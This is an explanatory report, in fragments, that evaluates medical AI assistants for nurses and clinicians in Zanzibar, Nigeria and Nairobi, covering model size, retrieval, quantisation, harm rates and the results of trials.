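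Gemma receives the three closest passages, the question and a page of standing instructions (the prompt). For the woman with nausea, the closest passage was a textbook section on managing severe vomiting in pregnancy. The other two came from an antenatal care guideline, which suggested ginger for milder cases.

Gemma's answer advised hospital care without delay, listed blood and urine tests and an ultrasound scan, and named three anti-sickness drugs and a steroid. A number after each point showed which passage it came from. The answer gave no doses because the passages contained none. It also repeated the textbook's mistake of calling all three anti-sickness drugs antihistamines, when only one of them is. That mistake would probably do no harm, but it shows how closely the model follows the passages the search retrieves.

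### How the developers measured quality

The developers tested MAM-AI mainly on two sets of questions, whose origins are described in *mamabench and mamaretrieval* (Ren, 2026). Kenyan nurses wrote the 312 vignettes, short descriptions of patients in primary care with a question about what to do. The other 1,209 items come from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations, in which doctors wrote a list of criteria for each good answer. A language model picked out the items on maternal, newborn, child and reproductive health based on the main clinical problem, so postnatal depression counted, for example, but a pregnant woman's wrist fracture did not.

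Another language model, gpt-oss-120b, graded the answers. To test this grader, the developers compared its grades with doctors' grades in 6,853 cases where a doctor had recorded whether an answer met a particular criterion. This is better than using an unchecked grader, but the doctors had graded other models' answers to HealthBench questions, and Ren points out that they were not midwifery specialists.

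For the Kenyan vignettes, the main measure of helpfulness is key-fact recall:

key-fact recall = key facts that appear in the answer ÷ key facts in the reference answer

If the reference answer to a question about a bleeding mother contains ten key facts and the model gives three of them, its recall is 0.3. The model may have left out the other seven, so a recall of 0.3 does not mean that 70% of its answer is wrong.

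The harm rate is the share of answers that are either dangerous, meaning they would injure a patient if the nurse followed them, or potentially harmful, meaning they carry a lesser risk. The HealthBench score adds points for criteria that an answer meets and subtracts points for things it should not have done, so it can be negative.

The developers ran most of the tests on a computing cluster. When they ran some of the same questions on a tablet, the answers scored at least as well on every measure. *Offline-First Quantized AI* (Okenla, John and colleagues, 2026), a later study of a similar assistant in Nigeria, lists the technical report on MAM-AI as withdrawn, without giving a reason. The MAM-AI results therefore need more caution than the detail of the tests might suggest.

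### Helpful answers and safe answers

The developers had two candidates of the same size, Gemma 4 E4B and the older Gemma 3n E4B. They tested both with three prompts, alongside Qwen3.5-397B, an open-weight model about 100 times larger that needs a data centre. All the models received the three passages from the search. The results for the 312 Kenyan vignettes were:

| Model | Prompt | Key-fact recall | "See a doctor" replies | Potentially harmful | Dangerous answers |
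|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | Original | 0.139 | 32.7% | 12.8% | 0 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | Clinician (used in MAM-AI) | 0.279 | 3.2% | 15.7% | 1 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | Clinician, with consultation steps | 0.338 | 1.6% | 17.0% | 0 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | Original | 0.297 | 1.9% | 24.4% | 4 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | Clinician | 0.351 | 0.6% | 31.4% | 11 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | Clinician, with consultation steps | 0.389 | 0.0% | 28.8% | 15 |
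| Qwen3.5-397B | Original | 0.295 | 0.3% | 8.3% | 1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Clinician | 0.420 | 0.0% | 12.5% | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Clinician, with consultation steps | 0.553 | 0.0% | 4.2% | 0 |

With the original prompt, Gemma 4's answers were safe largely because they contained so little guidance. In 102 of the 312 cases, the answer was to consult a doctor, with no explanation of what the nurse should do. That advice is reasonable for a patient at home but useless to a nurse who is the most senior person in the building.

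The clinician prompt states that the user is a trained nurse and instructs the model to give the first steps of treatment before advising referral. It allows the model to name standard drugs and doses, with a reminder to check them against the local protocol, and states that a place name never puts a question out of scope. With this prompt, "see a doctor" replies fell to ten and recall doubled, but potentially harmful answers rose from 40 to 49. The prompt mentions vignettes set in Kenya, so the developers evidently wrote it with this test in mind, and the gain may be smaller on new questions.

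Gemma 3n was more helpful with every prompt but also far more dangerous. In one vignette, a woman with repeated sexually transmitted infections had tested positive for syphilis. Gemma 3n recommended the right drug, benzathine penicillin, but at 250,000 units "in both hips" instead of the correct dose of 2.4 million units. Even 250,000 units in each hip would have been only about a fifth of what she needed. She would have believed she was cured, and if she later became pregnant, she could have passed the infection to her baby. In another case, Gemma 3n suggested ceftriaxone for a jaundiced newborn, in whom the drug can contribute to brain damage.

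The difference between four dangerous answers and none with the original prompt could be due to chance, but the difference between eleven and one with the clinician prompt is much harder to attribute to chance. The developers also had a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, review every answer that the judge had labelled dangerous. Claude agreed with the label for about 21 of Gemma 3n's 30 answers but not for Gemma 4's only one, which was correct first aid for a choking child. No clinician has confirmed these verdicts, and Claude did not review the answers that the judge had passed.

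Gemma 4 gave no dangerous answers in 312 cases, which is a good record, but 312 cases are too few to show that such answers are very rare. The true rate could still be as high as about 1%. At that rate, a nurse who asked ten questions a day would get a dangerous answer about every ten days.

A separate test produced the same ranking. The developers gave each model ideal passages for 2,989 questions and counted the answers that contradicted the passages or added unsupported clinical claims. Gemma 4 did so in 2.6% to 3.6% of answers, depending on the prompt, and Gemma 3n in 6.3% to 6.7%. Qwen, at 1.0% to 3.7%, was not much better than Gemma 4. These rates include only errors caught by an automatic detector. When the developers rechecked a sample of the answers that had passed and scaled up the result, the estimate for MAM-AI's model and prompt rose from 3.3% to 23%. They reject that figure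 because the recheck also counted true statements as errors if they were missing from the three passages, and because it gave Qwen an implausible 96%. The real rate is probably well below 23%, but the detector did miss some errors.

The developers chose Gemma 4. With the clinician prompt, Gemma 3n's answers contained about a quarter more of the key facts, but more than twice as many answers were at least potentially harmful. Gemma 4 is the better choice for nurses who may have nobody to check the advice. Even so, about one in six of its answers was at least potentially harmful. Whether that is acceptable depends on how often the same nurses make mistakes without the app, which the developers did not measure.

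### What more parameters would add

To find out how much model size matters, the developers tested models with 2 billion to 397 billion parameters on the Kenyan vignettes. They gave each model the clinician prompt but not the guideline passages, so the results depend on what each model had learned in training.

| Parameters | Key-fact recall | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 0.27 | 0.26 |
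| 4 billion (MAM-AI's model) | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| About 30 billion | Up to about 0.47 | 0.06 to 0.09 |
| 125 to 397 billion | 0.42 to 0.44 | No higher than at 30 billion |

Increasing model size from 4 billion to about 30 billion parameters made the answers more complete and roughly halved the harm rate. The HealthBench score rose about fivefold, almost entirely because the larger models' answers met more of the doctors' criteria. The larger models also gave almost no "see a doctor" replies. So the trade-off between helpfulness and safety that separated the two 4-billion-parameter models largely disappears in a mid-sized model.

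These results count against both the claim that small models are good enough and the idea that a clinic needs the largest model available. If they hold up, one server with a good graphics card could provide most of the improvement. The developers conclude that there is little reason to use a model with more than about 30 billion parameters.

That conclusion may depend on the prompt. The clinician prompt specifies answers of under 200 words unless a procedure needs more, which limits how many key facts even an excellent model can include. When the developers added consultation steps to the prompt and supplied guideline passages, the 397-billion-parameter model reached a recall of 0.553, higher than any model in the size comparison. They did not test a 30-billion-parameter model this way. The two largest models were also from an older generation than the best mid-sized ones, and the comparison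 included no closed frontier model.

Size also matters less than it appears to in the table when the models come from different generations. Gemma 3n and Gemma 4 E4B have the same nominal size, but one has twice the harm rate of the other. A ministry that specified "a 4-billion-parameter model" in a tender could get either one.

### Why storing the model in 4 bits cost so little

MAM-AI stores its parameters at 4 bits, while the larger models in the comparison ran at 8 or 16 bits. The lower precision could have explained the small models' poor results, so the developers tested the same Gemma 4 E4B at three levels of precision.

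| Bits per parameter | Key-fact recall | Harm rate | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.328 | 0.164 | 0.054 |
| 8 | 0.331 | 0.157 | 0.067 |
| 16 | 0.320 | 0.154 | 0.071 |

The 4-bit and 16-bit versions differed in harm by about three cases out of 312, and recall was slightly higher at 4 bits. Using 16 bits raised the HealthBench score by 0.017, while moving to a model of about 30 billion parameters raised it by about 0.2.

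Rounding does little damage mainly because a model rarely depends on any single parameter. Each number it computes is a sum of hundreds or thousands of products, and rounding makes some of these too large and others too small, so most of the errors cancel. Each small group of parameters also has its own scale, which keeps the rounding steps small where the parameters are small.

A programme with a fixed amount of memory would therefore do better with the largest model that fits at 4 bits than with a smaller one at higher precision. But the result covers only one model and English questions. Rounding might reduce performance more in a language the model handles less well, such as Swahili.

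### Good search, but no better answers

In MAM-AI, adding guideline passages made the average answer slightly worse, although developers often suggest retrieval as the remedy for a small model's limited knowledge. Under the clinician prompt, Gemma 4's key-fact recall was 0.328 without the passages and 0.279 with them, while the harm rate stayed at about 0.16.

The developers first had to find out whether the search was returning the wrong passages. Ren describes the test they used, which scores each passage from 0 to 6:

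score = topic × (content + guidance + focus)

Topic is scored 1 if the passage deals with the same clinical problem at the same stage of pregnancy or birth as the question, and 0 otherwise. The other three parts are each scored from 0 to 2. For a question about alternative doses of iron and folic acid, a footnote giving the exact substitute tablet would score 6 overall, while a paragraph on the cost of the tablets would score 0. A large language model graded almost 231,000 pairs of questions and passages in this way.

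A passage counts as useful if it scores at least 3. Of the passages EmbeddingGemma ranked in its top three, 78% were useful, compared with 48% for MAM-AI's previous search model. EmbeddingGemma came third of the seven search methods tested, about eight percentage points behind the best, which runs in the cloud. The developers conclude that search on the device is essentially solved.

That overstates how well the search works, because a language model wrote each of the 3,185 test questions from a passage in the collection, and the wording of a question tends to resemble the passage that answers it. Ren acknowledges that this favours search by embeddings. On the Kenyan vignettes, which nurses wrote without seeing the passages, only about 40% of the top three passages were useful. The collection was rarely the problem, since it contained something useful for 96.5% of the vignettes.

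Better search did not improve the answers either. Switching to EmbeddingGemma raised the share of useful passages for the vignettes from 27% to 40%, but recall barely changed. Adding a program that re-sorts the passages raised the share of useful passages to between 72% and 79% on the test questions, but again the answers did not improve.

Part of the explanation is that a 4-billion-parameter model tends to repeat what it receives. If the passages are vague, so is the answer, even when the model could give a more specific one on its own. The developers showed this in the case of the woman with nausea by replacing "severe nausea" with "hyperemesis gravidarum", the more precise medical term for severe vomiting in pregnancy. The search then missed the textbook section on treatment and returned a definition from the same textbook, a general passage that mentioned "an antiemetic" without naming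 one, and an exercise for students to find out the treatment. Gemma answered that an antiemetic "will be given", which was less precise than its advice for the original wording.

The added passages lowered HealthBench scores more in larger models, by 0.01 points at 4 billion parameters and 0.10 at 33 billion. This is probably because the larger models had already learned most of what the passages contained and the rest interfered with their answers.

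The similarity score, which measures how well a passage matches the question, is a poor guide to which passages to leave out. Even the strictest cut-off that the developers tried, which kept 11% of the passages, let through more unhelpful passages than specific and complete ones. It also discarded three-quarters of the specific and complete passages.

The developers also found 16 questions for which the search returned conflicting advice from the guidelines. For example, one WHO document puts the start of active labour at a cervical dilatation of 4 cm and another at 5 cm. The app has no rule for choosing between them.

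Okenla and colleagues, from the Nigerian organisation HelpMum, also found that retrieval made little difference on average. Their assistant searches by keywords and uses Gemma 4 E2B, the 2-billion-parameter version. They compared 74 answers written with retrieved passages to 74 written without. The passages left 52 answers about the same, improved 11 and worsened four. One of those four discussed a mother's diet when the question was which records she should keep. Another seven answers were worse with the passages, but for no clear reason.

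MAM-AI's developers have kept retrieval because it lets a nurse check the advice against its source and can supply local protocols that the model never learned. These are good reasons if the citations are right, but in the hyperemesis example the only citation is wrong. It follows a remark about a steroid and points to the students' exercise, although the information came from a different passage. The developers think the best remedy is to fine-tune the model to make better use of retrieved passages, but they have not yet tried it.

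### Memory and speed

Gemma 4 E4B uses about 3.3 GB of working memory. Android and the app need another 1.5 to 2 GB, so the developers require a device with at least 6 GB of memory and recommend 8 GB. The full installation is about 4.3 GB, which a programme could copy from a USB stick or memory card instead of downloading to each device.

All the speed tests used a OnePlus tablet with 16 GB of memory and one of the fastest mobile chips available. A typical answer took about 43 seconds on the tablet's main processor and 19 seconds on its graphics chip. The app uses the main processor by default because the graphics chips in many phones may not run the model properly.

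Most of the difference comes from reading the question and the passages. A graphics chip can process many tokens of a prompt at once, so the reply begins after about a second. The main processor has far less computing power, so it needs about 13 seconds to start replying with no passages and 55 seconds with 15. The developers wanted every answer to finish within a minute, which limits the app to about five passages on the main processor.

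On the graphics chip, which calculates at lower precision, the model produces only asterisks once the text passes about 5,000 tokens. The developers prevent this by limiting the text to 4,096 tokens.

The developers estimate that the app would take about twice as long on the cheaper chips in nurses' own phones, or almost a minute and a half per answer. They measured the tablet's time of 43 seconds with the original prompt, which produced many short "see a doctor" replies, so the current version probably takes longer even on the tablet. Nobody has measured how fast the app drains a battery or whether a phone overheats during a shift on a hot ward.

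Too little phone memory is likely to exclude more nurses than slow speed. According to Google, Crane AI Labs tested its offline assistant, also based on a 4-billion-parameter model, in Uganda's Luweero District and found that most health workers' phones did not have enough memory to run it.

Gemma 4 E2B is the obvious alternative for these phones. It needs about half the memory and answers in about 21 seconds on the tablet's main processor. But in the size comparison, the 2-billion-parameter model had a harm rate of 0.26, against 0.16 for the larger one. If a programme gave each nurse the best model her phone could run, the nurses with the cheapest phones would get harmful advice most often.

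Even the smaller model may not run on very cheap phones. MAM-AI's developers calculated from the model's published specifications that it would need a device with 4 GB of memory. When Okenla and colleagues tried it on a simulated 4 GB phone, the operating system shut it down before it had finished loading. It worked on a real Samsung phone with 6 GB, taking a median of 14.3 seconds per answer, but they tested only nine questions, none of which used retrieval.

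They also tried an even smaller model, Qwen3.5, with 0.8 billion parameters. It loaded on the simulated 4 GB phone but had not finished its first answer with retrieval after ten minutes. On a simulated phone with more memory, it was twice as fast as Gemma, but its answers often failed to account for what the user had said earlier, and it scored 2.2 out of 4 on this measure, against 3.9 for Gemma. If its answers don't account for an earlier message saying that a woman is 34 weeks pregnant, it could give her the wrong advice.

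### Nurses, clinicians and Swahili

No nurse in Zanzibar has used MAM-AI in a study. The developers planned one, but the funding came too late. It is therefore unknown whether nurses would have time to type in a case during a busy clinic, whether they would notice a bad answer, or whether their patients would do better.

Clinicians have not reviewed MAM-AI's answers either, so all the rates of harm and recall are based on answers graded by language models. The comparisons between models are probably more reliable than the rates, because a grader that is too strict or too lenient will usually be so with every model.

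The app also works only in English, although its users mostly speak Swahili. The developers withdrew a bilingual version of the prompt because they had not tested it. Both models were trained on many languages, so a nurse could in principle ask in Swahili and get an answer drawn from English guidelines, but nobody has measured how good those answers would be.

In HelpMum's study, published in November 2026, Okenla and colleagues had three clinicians rate Gemma 4 E2B's answers to 150 questions, and 147 met their standard. The two assistants' different jobs help explain why this result looks so much better than the harm rate of 0.26 for a model of the same size. HelpMum's assistant is mainly for mothers, caregivers and community health workers, and it must not diagnose or prescribe. About a third of the study's questions were routine, with no warning signs. The assistant is right to tell a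 mother with a severe headache and blurred vision to go to the hospital now, but a nurse at the hospital needs to know which drug to give and how much.

The reviewers also disagreed about how complete the answers were. Two gave an average of 3.97 out of 4, while the third gave 2.63. HelpMum's own doctors had written the questions and the standards for a good answer, and the conversations were simulated. The result supports using a 2-billion-parameter model to explain warning signs and vaccinations, with some human checking. It provides little evidence about whether such a model could help a nurse treat a haemorrhage.

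## A large cloud model in Nairobi clinics

Clinical officers at Penda Health have used AI Consult with tens of thousands of patients, and researchers have phoned thousands of those patients to find out whether they recovered. There is no comparable evidence for the assistants in Zanzibar and Nigeria. AI Consult runs on GPT-4o, a closed cloud model from OpenAI that was among the most capable available in 2024, so its results are also some evidence of how much a frontier model helps a clinic that can connect to one.

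Penda is a social enterprise with 16 clinics, mostly in low- and middle-income neighbourhoods of Nairobi. The clinics are open 24 hours a day, have their own laboratories and pharmacies, and together receive more than 1,000 daily visits.

### From typed notes to a coloured alert

A Penda officer types the patient's complaint, history, tests, diagnosis and medicines into separate boxes of an electronic record. Each time the officer moves on from a box, the system sends the notes so far, without the patient's name, to GPT-4o. The model also receives standing instructions that describe Penda's clinics, summarise treatment guidelines and give examples of serious and minor problems. It returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. According to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), this takes less than three seconds on average.

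Green means the model found no problem. Yellow appears as a bell, which the officer can open or ignore. Red is a pop-up that the officer has to acknowledge before continuing, but the officer can still leave the plan unchanged.

Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes the visit of a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. The clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, thought he had a cold. The tool then displayed a yellow alert about his fast heart rate, with advice to check his heart. Njeri heard a murmur, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. She finds about half of the tool's suggestions helpful and says the others are rarely wrong.

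Penda needed several attempts to get the timing of the alerts right. At first, the tool checked the notes only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Once many officers were using the tool at once, replies became so slow that Penda had to rewrite part of the code.

### What the clinics already had

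AI Consult needs a computer in the consulting room, power and a connection, all of which Penda had because it moved its records to the cloud in 2017. It needs the connection throughout the visit. In the 2025 study, it produced 155,450 responses across 20,589 visits, or between seven and eight per visit. If the connection drops for a few minutes, a warning about a drug may arrive after the patient has taken the first dose.

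Some officers used to write up their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicines, so the tool couldn't check the notes in time. Penda coached the officers to type during the visit.

Penda had already improved its care considerably without a language model. In 2019 and 2020 it added decision trees to its record system to remind officers of the guidelines for some common conditions. Within a year, alongside other quality work, adherence to guidelines rose from the national level of about 40% to over 90%. Korom and colleagues point out that the decision trees covered few conditions and did little for history-taking or diagnosis. But such software needs hardly any computing power and could run offline on a cheap phone, so a clinic without it might gain more from adding it than from a language model of any size.

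### Harmful advice in the first version

The first version of AI Consult, from February 2024, gave advice only when an officer clicked a button. Penda's quality team reviewed 100 cases and found no unsafe advice. A panel of physicians then examined 1,469 records from July to September 2024 and found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of them (7.8%), according to *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, 2026). If the true rate was 7.8%, the chance of finding no harmful advice in a random sample of 100 cases would be less than one in a thousand, so the two groups of reviewers probably applied different standards.

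The panel also found that the tool fully removed a risk in the officer's first notes in 118 cases, more than the 67 in which a harmful recommendation ended up in the final notes. But those 67 were 58% of all harmful recommendations, while officers changed their notes in only 38% of visits overall. Officers were not good at filtering out bad advice, which the tool's safety depends on.

### The study of 40,000 visits

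In early 2025 Penda gave the new version, which runs in the background, to a randomly chosen half of the officers in each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits and based their main results on a random sample of 5,666. The notes from each sampled visit went to one or two of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, who did not know whether the officer had the tool. The physicians scored four parts of each visit from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error.

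The study gives the relative reduction in errors and the number of visits needed to avoid one error. Together these imply the error rates:

error rate without the tool = (1 ÷ visits needed to avoid one error) ÷ relative reduction

The tool reduced diagnostic errors by 16% in relative terms, and Penda would need to use it in 18.1 visits to avoid one such error. The diagnostic error rate without the tool was therefore (1 ÷ 18.1) ÷ 0.16, or about 35%.

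| Type of error | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Relative reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% (22% to 41%) |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10% (1% to 19%) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7% to 24%) |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% (7% to 18%) |

These error rates are very high for clinics that follow guidelines far more closely than most in Kenya. UCSF's *AI-based clinical support in the real world* warns that the high starting rates and a non-standard measure of diagnostic error may have inflated the results. The warning applies most to absolute numbers, such as Korom and colleagues' estimate that the tool would prevent diagnostic errors in 22,000 of Penda's 400,000 visits a year and treatment errors in 29,000. A less strict panel would have found fewer errors to prevent.

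The physicians often disagreed. Their agreement on treatment errors, measured by kappa, was 0.22, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. At these error rates, two physicians judging the same visit would have agreed about whether the treatment was wrong about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Random disagreement of this kind tends to hide a real difference, so it does not explain the result.

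A more serious problem is that the physicians saw only the notes. Officers with the tool wrote longer notes, about 600 characters by the end of the study against 490 in the other group. If an officer examines a child's throat but doesn't record it, a physician reading the note will count an omission. AI Consult removes this "error" by prompting the officer to record the exam, but the child's care is the same.

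The study also compared officers who had both the tool and coaching with officers who had neither. In the first month, when officers had the tool but little encouragement to use it, treatment errors fell by 4%, which could easily be due to chance. Penda then appointed a champion in each clinic and showed officers how they ranked against colleagues in acting on red alerts. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20%, while it stayed at about 40% in the comparison group. OpenAI calls this effort crucial. Some of the improvement may have come from the attention officers received rather than from the alerts. OpenAI also paid for the study, chose the physicians and took part in the analysis.

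Some evidence suggests that officers learned from the alerts. Among officers who could see them, the share of visits in which the tool's first response was red for at least one part fell from 45% to 35%. The share did not fall among officers who couldn't see them.

Patients in the AI group did not clearly do better. When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group were not feeling better, against 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only about 39% answered. Patients' behaviour can also be a misleading guide to the quality of care. Those who had received an unsuitable medicine were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who had received only suitable ones (12.3%), perhaps because they had come wanting a medicine and received one.

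In March 2026 the Kenyan surgeon Nicholas Okumu cautioned against "premature celebration" of the tool. He noted in *Africa's AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully* (2026) that two studies of the tool had produced different results.

### The randomised trial

Agweyu and colleagues tested whether patients do better when clinicians use AI Consult, in a trial published in Nature Medicine in June 2026. The trial's sponsor, PATH (2025), hoped the tool would reduce missed diagnoses and spare patients unnecessary repeat visits. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers in Penda's 16 clinics to work with the tool (52) or without it (51), and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. They excluded routine check-ups and patients who needed emergency treatment on arrival.

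The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and Kenyan family physicians judged each reported event without knowing which group the patient was in. Fewer than 1% of patients were lost to follow-up, a far smaller share than in the 2025 study.

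Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients whose officers had the tool (2.2%), slightly more than the 94 of 4,654 whose officers did not (2.0%). After adjustment, however, the estimated odds of failure were lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% interval 0.55 to 1.08).

The odds of an event are the number of people who have it divided by the number who don't:

odds with the tool = 102 ÷ 4,591 = 0.0222

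odds without the tool = 94 ÷ 4,560 = 0.0206

raw odds ratio = 0.0222 ÷ 0.0206 = 1.08

An odds ratio above 1 means more failures with the tool. The adjustment moves it below 1 mainly because the two groups of officers were spread differently across clinics. The trial randomised officers, not patients, so some clinics had far more patients in one group than in the other. The clinic in Kawangware had 329 patients with the tool and 24 without, while Pipeline had 90 with it and 585 without. Zimmerman, the largest, supplied 23% of the AI group's patients and 9% of the other group's. If patients at some clinics are sicker, or more likely to return for other reasons, the group with more patients there will have more failures even if the tool has no effect.

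Two invented clinics show how this can reverse a result:

| | Failures without the tool | Failures with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A (sicker patients) | 40 of 1,000 (4%) | 60 of 2,000 (3%) |
| Clinic B (healthier patients) | 30 of 3,000 (1%) | 15 of 2,000 (0.75%) |
| Both clinics | 70 of 4,000 (1.75%) | 75 of 4,000 (1.88%) |

The tool cuts failures by a quarter in each clinic, but the combined failure rate is higher with the tool than without it. This is because half of the patients treated with the tool came from Clinic A, where failures are more common, compared with a quarter of those treated without it. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. The trial's statistical model accounts for it by giving each clinic its own baseline rate, so the model mostly compares officers in the same clinic. It also gives each officer a baseline, because patients who see the same officer are not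 independent.

The adjusted figure is the fairer comparison. The estimates favoured the tool in 14 of the 16 clinics, but that agreement is less convincing than it seems because the method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average. The analysis also depends on just 196 failures. The paper lists the number of patients in each clinic but not the number of failures, so readers can't reproduce the adjustment.

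The trial's best estimate is five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but the trial can't distinguish a small benefit from none. Michigan Public's article describes a 23% decrease in treatment failures, but the raw counts show no such decrease, and the adjusted interval runs from a 45% reduction in the odds to an 8% increase.

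The researchers had designed the trial to detect a much bigger effect, a halving of failures from 2% to 1%. To confirm a 23% reduction with the same assumptions about clustering and dropout, they would have needed roughly 45,000 patients. Bilal Mateen of PATH, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. The trial report gives a similar figure, over 100,000, for detecting modest changes in rarer events such as hospital admission and death. In this trial, 17 patients without the tool and 14 with it died or went to hospital, which is too few to compare the groups.

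### Better notes and unchanged prescribing

The six physicians on the trial's panel also rated the notes from 2,000 visits, and these ratings were clearly higher with the tool. The odds of a higher rating were 1.74 times as great for the diagnosis, 1.71 times for the treatment plan and 1.68 times for the completeness of the notes. If half of the visits without the tool reached a given rating for diagnosis, about 63% of those with it would, so an odds ratio of 1.74 does not mean that good diagnoses were 74% more common.

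These ratings share the weakness of those in the 2025 study, perhaps to a greater degree, because officers could copy the model's suggestions straight into the record. The trial also looked at specific decisions, which hardly changed. Among patients with a fever, 76% of the AI group received antibiotics, compared with 79% of the others. Officers with the tool were no better at diagnosing high blood pressure or malnutrition, or at limiting malaria drugs to patients who had tested positive. Some of these comparisons involved only a few dozen patients, so they could have missed an improvement.

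An experiment in two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria, suggests that notes can improve much more than care does (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026, *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*). Community health extension workers, who have a three-year diploma, saw 660 patients. They drafted a plan for each patient and revised it after feedback from a language model. A clinic doctor then examined and treated the same patient, and later compared the draft and revised plans without knowing which was which. The researchers also ran their own tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia.

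The workers liked the feedback and changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. Academic physicians who read only the notes preferred the revised plans, but the doctors who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement, and the revised plans were no closer to the plans those doctors had made. The feedback led workers to order fewer malaria tests that would have been negative but more negative tests for the other two conditions, and it did not help them find more disease. The workers followed about a third of the recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones that agreed with the doctor.

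The Kano result may not apply to Penda, whose tool is different and whose officers have more clinical responsibility. The doctors' plans are also an imperfect standard, though the laboratory tests don't depend on anyone's opinion. But the Kano study included a second examination of the patient, which both Nairobi studies lacked, and the apparent improvement almost disappeared. Better ratings for notes therefore don't prove that care improved.

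### A thousand red alerts

The trial's panel reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red alerts, its most serious warnings. It rated 494 as definitely safe and appropriate, 424 as mostly so and 40 as neutral. It rated the other 42 (4.2%) as unsafe or inappropriate, 31 of them somewhat and 11 clearly.

Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel thought their decision was justified in only 284 cases. Of the 716 decisions it considered unjustified, at least 484 were made by officers who had followed the advice at least in part, since officers ignored it in only 232 cases. The panel probably faulted most of these 484 decisions because the officer hadn't gone far enough in following the advice.

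A pop-up that an officer has to acknowledge may still not change the patient's care. Penda reviewed two deaths during the 2025 study. One patient was an infant with low oxygen whose officer had access to AI Consult. The tool produced several red alerts recommending oxygen, but nobody knows whether the officer saw them, because the pop-ups were unreliable at the time and Penda did not yet track whether officers saw alerts. The other patient was a young adult with chest pain whose officer was in the group without the tool. AI Consult was running silently for comparison and logged red alerts that nobody could see.

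The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* quotes one of the researchers, Alastair Denniston, as saying AI can fit safely into clinical work without undermining patients' trust. Patients were equally satisfied in both groups, and the panel linked none of the 33 serious events to the tool. But the study was too small to detect rare severe harm, according to the trial report.

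### Four cents per patient

GPT-4o cost an average of $0.04 per patient in the trial. Antibiotic spending averaged $3.85 per patient without the tool and was $0.15 lower with it after adjustment (interval $0.04 to $0.25). Over Penda's 400,000 annual visits, the model would cost $16,000 and the savings on antibiotics would be $60,000.

The saving is less certain than the cost. The researchers decided after the trial to look at spending, and they compared several kinds of medicine without correcting for the number of comparisons. Officers may have chosen cheaper antibiotics, since the share of patients with fever who received an antibiotic hardly changed. Patients and insurers would probably keep most of the saving, while Penda would pay for the model.

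Agweyu and colleagues acknowledge that the total cost of ownership could change their assessment of the cost. The $0.04 per visit covers only the tokens, not the computers, the connection, the record system, the engineers who rewrote the slow code, the staff who monitored alerts or the champions who coached their colleagues. OpenAI also gave Penda cloud credits and technical advice while it was developing the tool. As a rough guide to the other costs, Penda and its software supplier charge outsiders $700 to set up a demonstration copy and up to $500 a month to host it, enough to pay for the tokens used in 12,500 visits.

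Staff time could cost more than any of this. In the 2025 study, the median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without, so an officer who sees 20 patients in a shift would need more than an extra hour. In the trial, the median was 11 minutes in both groups. Officers may have become faster with practice, or the two studies may have measured time differently. A busy clinic would need to know which figure to expect before comparing the cloud model with one that runs on a phone or a local server.

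### Rural clinics, newer models and smaller ones

The tool could be either more or less useful in a rural public clinic than at Penda. Penda regularly audits its officers' work, which left the tool less room to improve care than it might have elsewhere. A nurse who works alone and rarely hears whether she was right could benefit more. But if she keeps paper records, she would have to type up each case just for the tool, and she may lack the tests and drugs it recommends. She would also be unlikely to have a champion on site, and the 2025 study found little effect on treatment without one. The trial can't show which of these differences matters more.

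GPT-4o is now well behind the best models. Penda chose it in early 2025 partly because models that reason at length before answering were too slow to be useful during a visit. Agweyu and colleagues expect newer models to do better, and describe their results as a benchmark at one point in time. A better model could produce fewer unsafe or inappropriate red alerts, which made up 4.2% of GPT-4o's red alerts, and might notice problems that GPT-4o missed. It would do less to improve how officers responded to the advice. The panel faulted their response in 72% of cases, although most of the advice was already good.

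Neither of the Nairobi studies tested a small model. Penda could switch to one without rebuilding AI Consult, because the tool relies on instructions to a general model. Speed would be an obstacle on a phone. The Zanzibar assistant took about 43 seconds per answer on a fast tablet, so seven or eight responses per visit would require more than five minutes of computing in an 11-minute consultation. AI Consult's answers may be shorter, but its instructions are long, and a phone's main processor processes long input slowly. A mid-sized model on a local server would be more likely to keep up.

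Unlike mistakes in an app that answers questions, a small model's false red alerts here would interrupt the visit, and Penda's early tests showed that officers begin to ignore alerts when there are too many. The possible benefit is also small, so a modest increase in harm could cancel it. The trial's best estimate, counting only treatment failures, is a gain of half a patient per 100, compared with the large model's net gain of nine per 100 in the earlier example of a district with 1,000 patients.

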